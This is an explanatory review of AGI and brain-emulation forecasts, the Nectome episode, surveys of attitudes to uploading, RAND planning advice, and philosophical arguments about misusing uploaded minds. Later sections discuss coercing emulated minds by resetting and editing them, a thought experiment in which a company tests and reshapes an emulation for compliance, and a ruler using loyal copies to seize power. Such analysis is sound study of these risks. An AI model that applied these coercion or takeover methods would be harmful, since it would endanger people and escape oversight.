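Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The largest change came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). They now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

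Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR's main estimate was that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. On that estimate, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72.

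This result counted heavily against the AI Futures Project's model. Three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions, the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. When Lifland and colleagues then kept only the model runs that matched METR's figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

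The underlying estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). If AI again accounts for 80% of the increase, an estimate of 1.4 puts its contribution at only about 1.3. Readers also cannot check most of the evidence, because Anthropic used its right to redact the material that METR had found most informative. METR warned that easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

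METR's finding and Naam's data could both be right. Anthropic's models may be improving faster on well-defined tasks while OpenAI's models still struggle with long, messy ones. Full automation in 2027 would require the faster progress to extend to long, messy tasks within about a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks the forecasters should have updated sooner, since AI companies had been describing this acceleration for months. His more cautious estimate seems better supported, because the new date relies heavily on one company's results over one year.

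### Why scores can rise while an AGI date moves later

The tournament's participants underestimated AI test scores, but other forecasters have predicted them quite well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, mostly followers of the newsletter AI Digest, who forecast the following results for the end of 2025:

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
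|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

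Half of these respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, which made them unusually optimistic about AI, yet they underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later. People can therefore agree about next year's test scores but disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how much the tests measure.

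Metaculus illustrates a different reason for the gap. Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait on its AGI questions has fallen from about 50 years to five. But in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the median date for its "weakly general" AI question was around 2026. By July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, even though AI had passed one test after another in the meantime.

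The question requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, answer a set of questions that depend on common sense, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. The date of success is when the last of these is achieved. Language models became very good at the exam years ago, so further improvement there cannot bring the date forward. A company has little commercial reason to train its best model on a 1984 video game or to arrange a formal Turing test under the right rules.

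Part of the move to 2028 may also come from time passing without success. Metaculus's narrow criteria may here delay the official date until long after most people would agree that AI is at least weakly general, although Sarma and colleagues worry that these criteria make its AGI dates too early.

### Uploading after superintelligence

Metaculus also has several questions on uploading. In October 2025, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) showed a 1% chance that emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. On a related question, the median date for fully emulating a human brain was November 2073, with a range from 2042 to 2207. A month later the median was March 2073. Both dates are close to the median of 2064 in Sandberg's model and much earlier than the neuroscientists' 2125, but only 173 people had answered, and the range is wide.

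The wait after superintelligence is much shorter in AI 2027. In one of its two endings, robots scan the brains of dead people in 2030, less than three years after superintelligence arrives, and store the copies for study or possible revival. Scanning and storing a brain is only the first step towards an upload, but AI 2027 evidently assumes that superintelligent machines would finish the rest quickly.

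The argument for a short wait is that millions of copies of a superintelligence could work on the problem at once. They could trace neurons and correct mistakes in the maps without human help, which would remove most of the cost in the Wellcome Trust's estimate for a mouse. They could also design better microscopes and run factories to build them. If superintelligence arrived in 2035, uploading could follow three years later, in 2038, even if human neuroscience had progressed slowly until then.

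Several bottlenecks would remain because they are physical. With the best current method for mapping brain tissue by swelling it, one microscope images about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so scanning one in a year would take roughly 900,000 microscopes. Faster optics that already exist for coarser images might reduce this to about 16,000, which a rich society could build. Preparing the tissue would still take weeks.

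Experiments on living cells may be harder to speed up. Nerve cells grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before testing, and an experiment on how a memory changes over a month takes a month. Computer simulations of cells could replace some experiments, but only if the simulations were already accurate. It would also be prudent for the machines to emulate at least one mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it, in case the scan missed something essential. On optimistic assumptions, these steps take about seven to twenty months in total. The gap in AI 2027 is therefore physically possible, but it leaves little time for unexpected problems, and nobody yet knows what a scan has to record.

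People would also have to want uploads and permit them. Once cheaper machines could do any intellectual work, employers would have little reason to pay for emulated workers, and demand would come mainly from scientists and people hoping to survive. The median forecast on Metaculus' *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (2019) was that the first emulation would cost $7,620 per hour of experience, or about $67 million per year. The median forecast for the most people uploaded in any five years was 82,500. Both forecasts came from small groups, but they suggest that forecasters expect uploading to remain rare for some time after it becomes possible.

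Metaculus's median of 2073 therefore has the same problem as the neuroscientists' 2125. Anyone who accepts it and also expects superintelligence in the next few years has to believe that the bottlenecks, or a lack of interest, would delay uploading by about four decades. That is possible, especially if governments forbid the work, but the physical steps alone do not seem to require such a long delay.

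### The case for uploads first

Robin Hanson predicted the opposite order in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which describes a society of uploads, or "ems". He expected them within about a century, before anyone had written software as capable as a person. Like Sandberg and Bostrom, he thought that emulation needed no theory of how thought works, whereas AI seemed to need one. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their specialities had come in the previous 20 years, and they typically answered 5–10% of the way to human level. At that rate, AI would take 200 to 400 years in total to reach human level.

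Hanson extrapolated from those answers and assumed that AI would continue to improve at roughly the rate researchers had seen, but large neural networks then improved much faster without the missing theory. Emulation still has the advantage he described, but scanners and cell models have improved too slowly for anyone to use it.

Uploads could still come first if people stopped AI short of human level for several decades and continued brain research. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody does this. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If Sandberg's median date for uploading is right, a pause would have to last until the 2060s to change the order, and governments would have to treat emulation differently from AI.

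## How the public and institutions received the forecasts

What people think of the forecasts will help determine whether anyone pauses AI or permits uploading. Kurzweil's critics argued about his accuracy, and the neuroscientists who protested against the Human Brain Project expected it to fail. But people may also object to uploading even if it works, and psychologists have studied who objects.

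### Who approves of uploading

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (2018), Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues gave 952 people a short story modelled on one by Moravec. In the story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy each neuron's function to a computer. The machines then shut down, his body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated how strongly they agreed, for example, that he had acted irresponsibly or should be punished.

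| Study | Participants | What varied in the story | Went with approval | Went with condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 268 Americans, online | Nothing | Interest in science fiction | Purity, religiosity |
| 1 | 160 visitors to a Finnish library | Whether the mind went to a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain | Interest in science fiction | Purity, respect for authority, concern about harm |
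| 2 | 221 visitors to the same library | Whether the scientist's heart stopped, and whether the story described his feelings afterwards | Interest in science fiction | Purity, sexual disgust, concern about harm |
| 3 | 303 people from Finnish student associations, online | Nothing | Interest in science fiction | Purity, sexual disgust |

"Purity" is a score on a standard questionnaire about moral attitudes that measures how much a person cares about things like decency and chastity. Interest in science fiction and concern for purity predicted people's reactions in all four studies. The links with authority and harm did not appear in study 3 or the pilot, and Laakasuo and colleagues dismissed them as probable false positives. Fear of infection made no difference. In the last two studies, the scientist swallowed a capsule in case the needle used earlier had put people off, but the main results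 stayed the same.

None of the changes to the story had a statistically significant effect. Laakasuo and colleagues concluded that people object to the transfer itself, wherever the mind ends up. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because study 1 had only about 40 people per version and could easily have missed a modest difference.

The effects were also fairly small. In study 3, each extra point on the seven-point science fiction scale was associated with about a fifth of a point more approval, and science fiction, purity and sexual disgust together explained only 9% of the variation. In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021), Laakasuo said his team had repeated the result for sexual disgust "over and over again" and still could not explain it.

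In study 2, people who feared death more were more likely to approve of uploading, although the link weakened once the analysis included disgust. Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemned suicide were more likely to approve, which they take as a sign that people see uploading as a way to extend life. This may be a mistake, because they describe higher scores on the suicide questions as meaning greater acceptance of suicide, and higher scores went with more approval of uploading. Unless the researchers reversed the scale before the analysis, people who accepted suicide were the ones more likely to approve.

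A later survey of 1,007 people, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality*, looked more closely at religious belief. People who believed in a soul or an afterlife, and also felt strongly that their existence mattered, were the least likely to approve of mind uploading. This fits the idea that uploading appeals most to people who expect death to be the end, but a survey taken at one time cannot show that belief causes the disapproval.

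These studies are better evidence of who approves of uploading than of how many people do, because library visitors, students and paid online volunteers do not represent the public. The upload also works in the story participants read, so someone could approve of the scientist and still think that nobody will ever do what he did.

### Nectome's waiting list

A few people have risked money on the forecasts. Nectome, an American start-up, offered to preserve people's brains until they could be scanned and uploaded. MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”* (2018) reported that in March 2018 the company's co-founder was about to present the plan to investors at Y Combinator, a programme for new companies. Technicians would connect a terminally ill patient to a heart-lung machine and, with the patient under general anaesthetic, pump embalming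 chemicals into the arteries of the neck. The procedure would kill the patient, but the company had consulted lawyers and believed that California's law on assisted dying would allow it.

The service was not for sale, but 25 people had paid a refundable $10,000 deposit to join a waiting list. One was Sam Altman, then known mainly as an investor, who was fairly sure that people would digitise minds within his lifetime. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," he said. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who supports brain preservation, told the same magazine that mapping a whole brain's connections might be possible in 100 years. Either forecast could justify joining the list, because a preserved brain can be stored until uploading is possible. Hayworth nevertheless wanted the company to publish its method in a medical journal before selling anything, and thought that taking deposits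 might already have been improper.

Nectome's co-founder had helped to preserve a pig's brain so well that an electron microscope could show every synapse, work that won an $80,000 prize. The US National Institute of Mental Health had awarded the company $960,000, about a third of which was going to the laboratory of Edward Boyden, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The MIT Media Lab later said that Boyden's group was using the money for basic research on mouse brains, and that he had no personal affiliation with the company.

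Critics thought Nectome's connection to MIT made the company look more credible than it was. Sten Linnarsson of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden called the company's basic proposition false and feared that people would kill themselves to donate their brains, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *MIT Media Lab halts relationship with startup Nectome* (2018). Within weeks, MIT announced that it would end the contract. UPI (2018) reported that MIT cited the science behind Nectome's commercial plans and some of the company's public statements, and said that nobody knew whether any method preserves all the molecules involved in memory or whether anyone could recreate a person's consciousness.

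MIT's position has held up better than Linnarsson's. In the memory survey six years later, neuroscientists gave a median estimate of 41% for the chance that a well-preserved brain keeps enough information to decode some memories. That is far too uncertain to justify selling a fatal procedure as a backup, but too high to call the idea simply false.

Nectome replied that brain preservation could benefit humanity "only if it is developed in the light", with advice from doctors and neuroscientists, according to the BBC's *Brain back-up firm Nectome loses link to MIT*. Genetic Literacy Project's *Controversial brain preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance* (2019) reported that by early 2019 the company's founder was describing the people on the list as 30 "early supporters" of his research and saying the company had not promised or offered them anything.

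Nectome still exists, but according to a 2026 article on the Argentine website Formosa Deportiva, it still does not provide the service Altman paid a deposit for. The same article nevertheless counts Nectome among about half a dozen companies offering preservation. Nectome now proposes to start preservation within minutes after legal death instead of while the patient is alive. In *Biostasis*, a research plan for the field, McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues (2024) say that every jurisdiction they know of requires preservation teams to wait until a health professional has declared death.

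Delay after death makes a brain harder to preserve. In a draft paper from March 2026 that had not yet been peer-reviewed, Nectome's co-founder reported preserving whole pig brains well enough to trace their wiring. For a human brain, technicians would have to start washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, so they would need to wait nearby while the patient died. The company's first attempt on a human brain, in February 2018, began two and a half hours after death, more than ten times that limit.

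Press coverage has become calmer. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), ChinaTechNews' reproduction of an October 2026 MIT Technology Review feature, treats such projects as long shots whose research might be useful even if nobody becomes immortal. It lists the status of conscious software copies of people as "available in unconscious formats".

### What doctors think of preservation

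Doctors would have to cooperate with any such service. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 334 US physicians in October 2025 for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), using Sermo, an online network for health professionals. They had also run the survey of neuroscientists and have the same interests in the result.

Physicians in one survey considered a hypothetical elderly patient whom a team preserves within minutes of cardiac arrest. Scans and tissue samples then show that the brain is intact down to its synapses and that important molecules are still in place. The median physician gave a 25.5% chance that the brain still held enough of the patient's memory and personality for revival to be technically possible, even in the distant future. This estimate assumes excellent preservation and leaves out whether anyone will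 develop the technology, keep the brain safe until then and choose to use it. If those had a combined chance of 10%, the patient's chance of being revived would be about 2.6%.

Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons are weirdly optimistic about cryonics for life extension, survey finds* reports that neurosurgeons gave a median of 72%. The paper describes the answers as roughly consistent across specialties, which is hard to reconcile with such a large gap between neurosurgeons and the rest. The researchers set a limit of 40 neurosurgeons, so the figure comes from a small group, and neurosurgeons are not necessarily experts on how brains store memories.

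The physicians' views on what patients should be allowed to do are more useful, because doctors have relevant experience there. About 71% would allow a dying patient to take a blood thinner solely to improve preservation. For patients who had chosen assisted dying, 68% thought it should be legal to begin preservation after death, and 44% thought it should be legal to begin once the drugs had made the patient unconscious but before the heart stopped. About 29% opposed the earlier start.

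That is more support than the reaction to Nectome would suggest, but in the survey the patient has already taken a fatal drug, whereas in Nectome's original plan the embalming itself would have caused death. The physicians could also accept a patient's choice of preservation without believing it would work. Only 28% found it plausible that preservation could lead to revival, yet 49% felt comfortable with a terminally ill patient paying for it and 58% agreed that helping such a patient could be compassionate care.

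Few people have chosen preservation so far. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that organisations report having preserved several hundred people worldwide, and that thousands more have signed up.

### RAND's advice to governments

Governments also have to decide whether to prepare for AGI, which may never come. In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise them to use AGI forecasts as scenarios for planning. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because the consequences would be so serious. Governments could likewise plan for AGI arriving early, late or by an unexpected route, and look for measures that would help in all these cases, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems.

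Sarma and colleagues would base other policies on different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what a model can do, even before its release, while help for workers can follow observed effects on jobs if governments have already built the necessary programmes. They also suggest that planners should reconsider their assumptions if they see certain signs, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They do not want these signs to trigger a fixed response, because people will disagree at the time about what a result means.

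This approach works best for cheap measures. Suppose a testing laboratory costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of damage if AGI arrived by 2030. It is worth building if the chance of AGI by then is above 2%, so an official who believes the chance is 20% and one who believes it is 60% should both approve it. If a measure costs $20 billion and prevents the same damage, the threshold rises to 40%, and only the second official should approve it. The disputed probabilities therefore still matter for expensive decisions, such as halting AI development.

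Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that preparing too much could do harm. Early regulation could favour large companies that can afford to comply, or hold back research whose lost benefits could never be measured. But some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and if they are right, many of the recommended institutions would not be ready in time.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

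A forecast can also affect the event it predicts. Optimistic forecasts attract money and researchers, which may speed up development, and pessimistic ones can have the opposite effect. Sarma and colleagues use the example of Moore's law, which Gordon Moore called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It began as an observation about chips, but the semiconductor industry adopted it as a baseline for planning, and companies knew they would fall behind if they failed to keep up.

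Moravec and Kurzweil based their hardware forecasts on a trend that a rich industry was working hard to maintain. Their accuracy is therefore weaker evidence for extrapolating trends that have no such industry behind them, such as the cost of mapping neurons. Belief in a forecast is not enough to make it come true. Markram's forecast helped to attract a very large budget, but the money did not produce the brain model he had predicted.

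People who act on a warning can prevent the outcome it predicted, which complicates scoring. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 an 80% chance if nobody intervenes and a 20% chance if governments impose a pause, and thinks a pause is 25% likely. The overall forecast is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%, or 65%. If governments then impose the pause and AGI does not arrive, the overall forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.42, while the forecast for a world with a pause gets 0.04. Recording the separate forecasts is fairer to the forecaster. Sarma and colleagues point out that it is also more useful to governments, which cannot tell from a single probability whether their own actions would change it.

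### Two responses to short timelines

In July 2026, staff at AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked for the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, while leading executives were urging caution, according to the Associated Press.

Sarma and colleagues observe that people who accept the same forecast can still choose different policies because their aims and tolerance for risk differ. Someone who expects AI to automate its own development soon may want a way to slow it down, or may want above all to reach that point before a rival country does. Each policy could also affect when this happens. A credible promise never to restrict AI encourages companies to invest and rivals to hurry, while a working way to slow development would make a late arrival more likely.

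The letter asked for the ability to pause AI. Having that ability has fewer drawbacks than using it, and is worthwhile even if the chance of needing it is fairly low. A pause would delay medicines and other benefits, so it would need stronger evidence. A vow never to stifle AI leaves room for testing and planning, but taken literally it rules out a pause whatever the evidence. The forecasters behind AI 2027, who called for an industry-wide pause in November, think the evidence is already strong enough.

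## Arguments that uploaded minds could be misused

The psychologists' surveys asked people to judge a scientist who uploaded himself, but philosophers and writers on AI safety have worried more about what other people could do to an uploaded mind. Because no upload exists, both the arguments that one could be misused and the replies to them rely on reasoning and on analogies with software piracy, slavery, kidnapping and the care of children.

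### What makes an upload easy to abuse

An upload would be a set of files and a program that keeps updating them. Whoever controlled the computer could copy the files, stop the program, restart it from an earlier saved state, run it faster or slower, or change what the files contain. Sandberg (2014) warned in *Ethics of brain emulations* that anybody with access to the system could erase or alter an upload, or copy it without leaving a trace. The upload might also have no legal rights, and its owner could run it where no inspector would look.

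Even changing an upload's speed could harm it. In a talk that Gizmodo covered, Sandberg asked whether an upload has a right to run in real time. If an owner slowed an upload to a thousandth of normal speed, its mind would remain intact, but nearly three years would pass outside for each day it experienced.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one party is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. An upload would depend on whoever ran it for computing power and for everything it saw and heard, as completely as a small child depends on others, and perhaps for its whole existence. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so an upload that could move between a dozen independent computer operators would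 be much less vulnerable.

The feared misuses need different things, and a reply that defeats one may not affect another.

| Misuse | What it needs | What makes it worse | What remains if uploads are not conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a mind | Copying, and a computer to run the copy | Secrecy | The original person's loss of privacy and control |
| Forced labour | Running copies that cooperate | Resetting, editing, no legal rights | Use of a person's skills without consent |
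| Torture or coercion | Running an upload in secret | Speed, resetting | Threats to relatives who believe the copy can suffer |
| Extraction of memories | A preserved brain, a scan and a way to decode it | Weak privacy rights after death | All of it |
| Impersonation | A copy that behaves convincingly | Editing | All of it |
| Seizure of power | Many loyal copies, with weapons | Resetting, speed | All of it, except harm to the copies |

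### Stealing a mind

A thief who copied an upload would leave the original in place, so the victim might never find out. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expects the temptation to pirate uploads to be enormous. In an economy that ran on emulated workers, those workers would make up a much larger share of business costs than any software does today, so piracy would save a company far more. Hanson's *The Age of Em* also treats mind theft as a serious danger.

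*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that the danger depends largely on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can control who uses their processors, but more likely to destabilise world politics if processor time is easy to steal. They tentatively favour publishing the technology openly, which they think would make it safer if the computers can be kept secure and possibly more dangerous if they cannot. Their preference for openness looks optimistic, since thieves still regularly take data from well-defended organisations.

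Encryption would protect a stored upload, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt the files to run them, and whoever controls the computer can then read them. Sandberg suggested tamper-resistant hardware and encrypted simulation, which would keep the files secret even while the upload runs. Existing methods for computing on encrypted data are typically thousands of times slower than normal computing. At the doubling times used for the hardware forecasts, a thousandfold slowdown would put secure uploads 15 to 25 years behind insecure ones.

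The size of an upload would make it harder to steal at first. A level 5 emulation would take up 10,000 terabytes by the 2008 roadmap's figures. Copying that over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about three months, and an employee carrying it out of the building would need several hundred large hard drives. A thief would also need the software that runs the emulation, but that would be freely available if it were open source, as Eckersley and Sandberg favour.

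Someone who stole an emulation would have to pay for the computing to run it. Metaculus forecasters expected the first emulation to cost $7,620 per hour of experience, and at that price using a stolen one as a worker would lose money. If the price halved every 18 months, it would fall to $10 an hour after about 14 years. But if neuroscience is the last obstacle to emulation, computing could already be cheap when the first one runs, as in some runs of Sandberg's Monte Carlo model, and there might be no such delay. This is one reason Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, while processors were slow enough to make its effects gradual.

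### Forcing copies to work

Shulman describes how an employer could save an upload when it is rested and working at its best, start a fresh copy for each short job, and delete the copy when the job is done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The employer could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest.

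In Shulman's account, the copies are willing, and some might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out, a comparison he takes from Hanson. An employer who copied and deleted minds that objected would be enslaving them, but might gain little from it. Following Hanson, Shulman expects companies to keep making copies until wages fall to the price of the hardware. A captive needs the same hardware as a volunteer, so by then the employer would save almost nothing by refusing to pay. Force would be most profitable earlier, while wages were still high, or when someone with a rare skill refused to sell it.

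A captive upload could refuse to work, but its captor could weaken that defence by repeatedly restarting it with no memory of earlier attempts. The captor could try different promises and lies, learning from each attempt. If the upload agreed to cooperate on only one attempt in a hundred, a captor who restarted it 300 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and could then copy the version that agreed.

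Sabotage is harder to overcome because the captor has to recognise it. Anyone can check whether a password opens an account, but a captive engineer could hide a flaw in a design that nobody else understands. Uploads would therefore be most able to resist when their work is hard to check.

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) combines many of these techniques in an imaginary case. A company builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. It tricks her into thinking she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory and adjusts her mind until she behaves acceptably. It finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just had a nap and a pleasant holiday. In one stage of testing, she experiences about 10 million years in just under two years. The company later prepares special editions of her for militaries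 and totalitarian regimes.

Bradley and Saad say that Emma's story is not a prediction of how a typical emulation would be treated. Most of her treatment is not misuse in the sense of intended harm, because the company is trying to make her safe and useful. But a malicious owner could use the company's tools, and the case gives a plausible reason why well-meaning people would develop them.

### Torture, hostages and consciousness

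To torture an upload, someone who wanted to do it would need an upload that can suffer and a hidden computer to run it on. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say that how a digital mind experiences time depends on how fast the computer runs. At a thousand times normal speed, an upload would live through about six weeks in an hour, so rescuers would have very little time to reach it before it had suffered for a long time.

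Running an uploaded mind faster takes proportionally more computing power, so speed would not make suffering cheaper. A thousand years of experience would cost about $67 billion at the price Metaculus's forecasters gave, $88 million at $10 an hour, and $88,000 at one cent an hour. Cost would rule out the most horrifying cases at first, but eventually it might not prevent them.

A kidnapper could also threaten a stolen copy to extort money from the original person or from relatives. Nobody who paid could be sure that the kidnapper had deleted every copy, but this uncertainty would be only a partial defence. Companies face the same uncertainty when criminals steal their data and threaten to publish it, and some pay anyway.

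An upload can suffer only if it is conscious. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, defends the view that a good enough upload would be conscious. Suppose surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with devices that did exactly the same job. The person's behaviour would not change, so if consciousness faded during the operation, the person would still sincerely insist that nothing was missing, which Chalmers finds implausible. This is a good argument against the idea that silicon itself prevents consciousness. It is less persuasive against the view that consciousness depends on the chemistry of real neurons, since no program could then reproduce everything consciousness requires.

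According to BioEdge, Sandberg recommends assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. This caution seems right for torture, because wrongly protecting an unconscious program would do much less harm than wrongly permitting the torture of a conscious one. Whether the upload is conscious matters far less for theft, impersonation or a coup, which would harm ordinary people either way.

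### Legal protection and its enforcers

Sandberg also proposed that uploads should have strict privacy and should either own the hardware they run on or have legal protection for it, since the hardware is in a sense their body. Chomanski objects that ordinary people would have to enforce such laws and could abuse their power just as an owner could. He cites studies in which investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing. He also finds little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect research participants.

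Chomanski uses a thought experiment to show how much depends on institutions. A genie offers a man the chance to turn a frozen embryo into a living child, along with a device that controls the child's moods and intelligence and can kill the child instantly. Accepting would be permissible in a world where everyone reliably did the right thing, and clearly wrong in a world of sadists. In the real world, whether it is permissible depends on what would stop the man from using the device. Uploading differs in that the original person may have agreed to it, but that consent would not cover a thief's use of the upload.

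Chomanski prefers competition to a single protector. Uploads would earn money and pay rival protection agencies, or choose between countries competing for their taxes, and could leave any that failed them. People could sign a contract with an agency before being uploaded. Such protection would help an upload that had an income and could contact the outside world. But if wages fell to the price of hardware, as Hanson and Shulman expect, uploads would have nothing left to spend on protection. A stolen copy running in secret would have no income and no contact with an agency.

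Chomanski replies that a secret project would need many staff and resources, and that agencies might detect it from its energy use. This is convincing as long as an upload needs a supercomputer, but not once it can run on a few ordinary machines. His doubts about enforcement also apply to some laws more than others. An owner's power over an upload, unlike a court's, would be almost total and mostly private. Legal rights would give uploads in the open economy some protection, even if they could not protect every hidden copy.

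### Stolen memories and false identities

Someone might be able to extract a secret from a preserved brain without running it. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists whether a complete static map of a brain could reveal at least one specific memory, such as a password. About 46% agreed that it could in principle, and 32% disagreed. About 43% thought that reading a memory might also require information about the animal's experiences and mental states, which a thief might not have.

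Stealing information from a preserved brain would be difficult in practice. Guards can watch a brain even though nobody can encrypt it, and the scanning methods that researchers now propose would destroy it, making the theft obvious. Few people have been preserved, and most of their passwords will be useless long before anyone can decode them. Family secrets or evidence of a crime could stay valuable for longer. People who choose preservation also have to trust custodians who have not been born yet.

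Impersonation hardly requires uploading, because a language model can already imitate someone's style at a tiny fraction of the cost. An upload would also have the person's unwritten memories, so it could answer a question that only a spouse would think to ask, but it would not have a physical key or a code that the person had not memorized. An impostor using an unwilling upload would also have to let it speak to outsiders, which would give it a chance to warn them.

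### An army of identical copies

A ruler who wants to seize power normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. Shulman describes how uploads could remove this obstacle. The ruler would find one loyal upload, test it in staged situations and inspect its software, then copy it to fill the army, the police and the civil service. Every copy would start with the same motives. The ruler would replace each copy after a short period of work, before experience could change its loyalties, with a fresh one from the same saved state. The ruler could even assign a separate copy to watch each of the other residents.

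Shulman uses the word superorganism for a group of emulations that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He thinks such a group might also be more willing to go to war. For example, a first strike might destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation that would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would lose copies that it could replace after winning.

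He also describes benefits. The same police force could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Two hostile states could check compliance with a treaty using joint teams of inspectors and regularly reset them so that they could not take military secrets home. Whether superorganisms would be dangerous therefore depends a great deal on who controlled them first.

Identical copies would share weaknesses as well as loyalties. If 1,000 human soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, about ten will refuse. If the soldiers are instead 1,000 copies of one upload in exactly the same situation, there is a 99% chance that none refuses and a 1% chance that all do. Many plotters would accept those odds, but they would have to trust tests that cannot cover every situation, and an upload capable of running a ministry might be able to hide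 its opinions. Frequent resetting would also make uploads less useful, since a police officer who forgot everything each week could not get to know a district.

Few people may be willing to let others delete them, but a ruler who can search through millions of candidates needs only one suitable mind, so the exact proportion hardly matters. Shulman mentions a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. He acknowledges that this does not show what they would think about copies that exist side by side.

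Cost would be a stronger defence at first. At the price Metaculus's forecasters gave, a million copies would cost $67 trillion a year, roughly half of the world's economic output. If the price halved ten times, they would cost about $65 billion a year, which a large state could afford. The copies would also need robots or other machines to do physical work.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson describes Shulman's paper as an auxiliary argument for a belief Hanson had debated with Yudkowsky, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Shulman's case that uploads could form loyal armies is stronger than the case for a single world ruler, because rival states could build loyal armies too. If equally capable AI systems came first, a ruler could copy those instead and would have little need for uploads.

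### Machiavellianism and approval of uploading

Another fear is that a selfish person will become the first upload, improve their own mind, and use the advantage to control everyone else. In *The dark path to eternal life* (2021), Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues investigated whether uploading appeals to selfish people. They recruited 1,043 adults through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and analysed the answers of 1,007. The participants filled in questionnaires about disgust and antisocial traits, judged 12 moral dilemmas, and then rated the conduct of a scientist who uploads himself.

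Machiavellianism is a tendency to manipulate other people in calculated, selfish ways. Its correlation with approval of the scientist was 0.18, so it accounted for only about 3% of the variation in approval. If both scores followed a bell curve, about 56% of people with above-average Machiavellianism would approve more than average, compared with 44% of everyone else. Sexual disgust (−0.32) and willingness to sacrifice one person to save several (0.26) correlated more strongly with approval.

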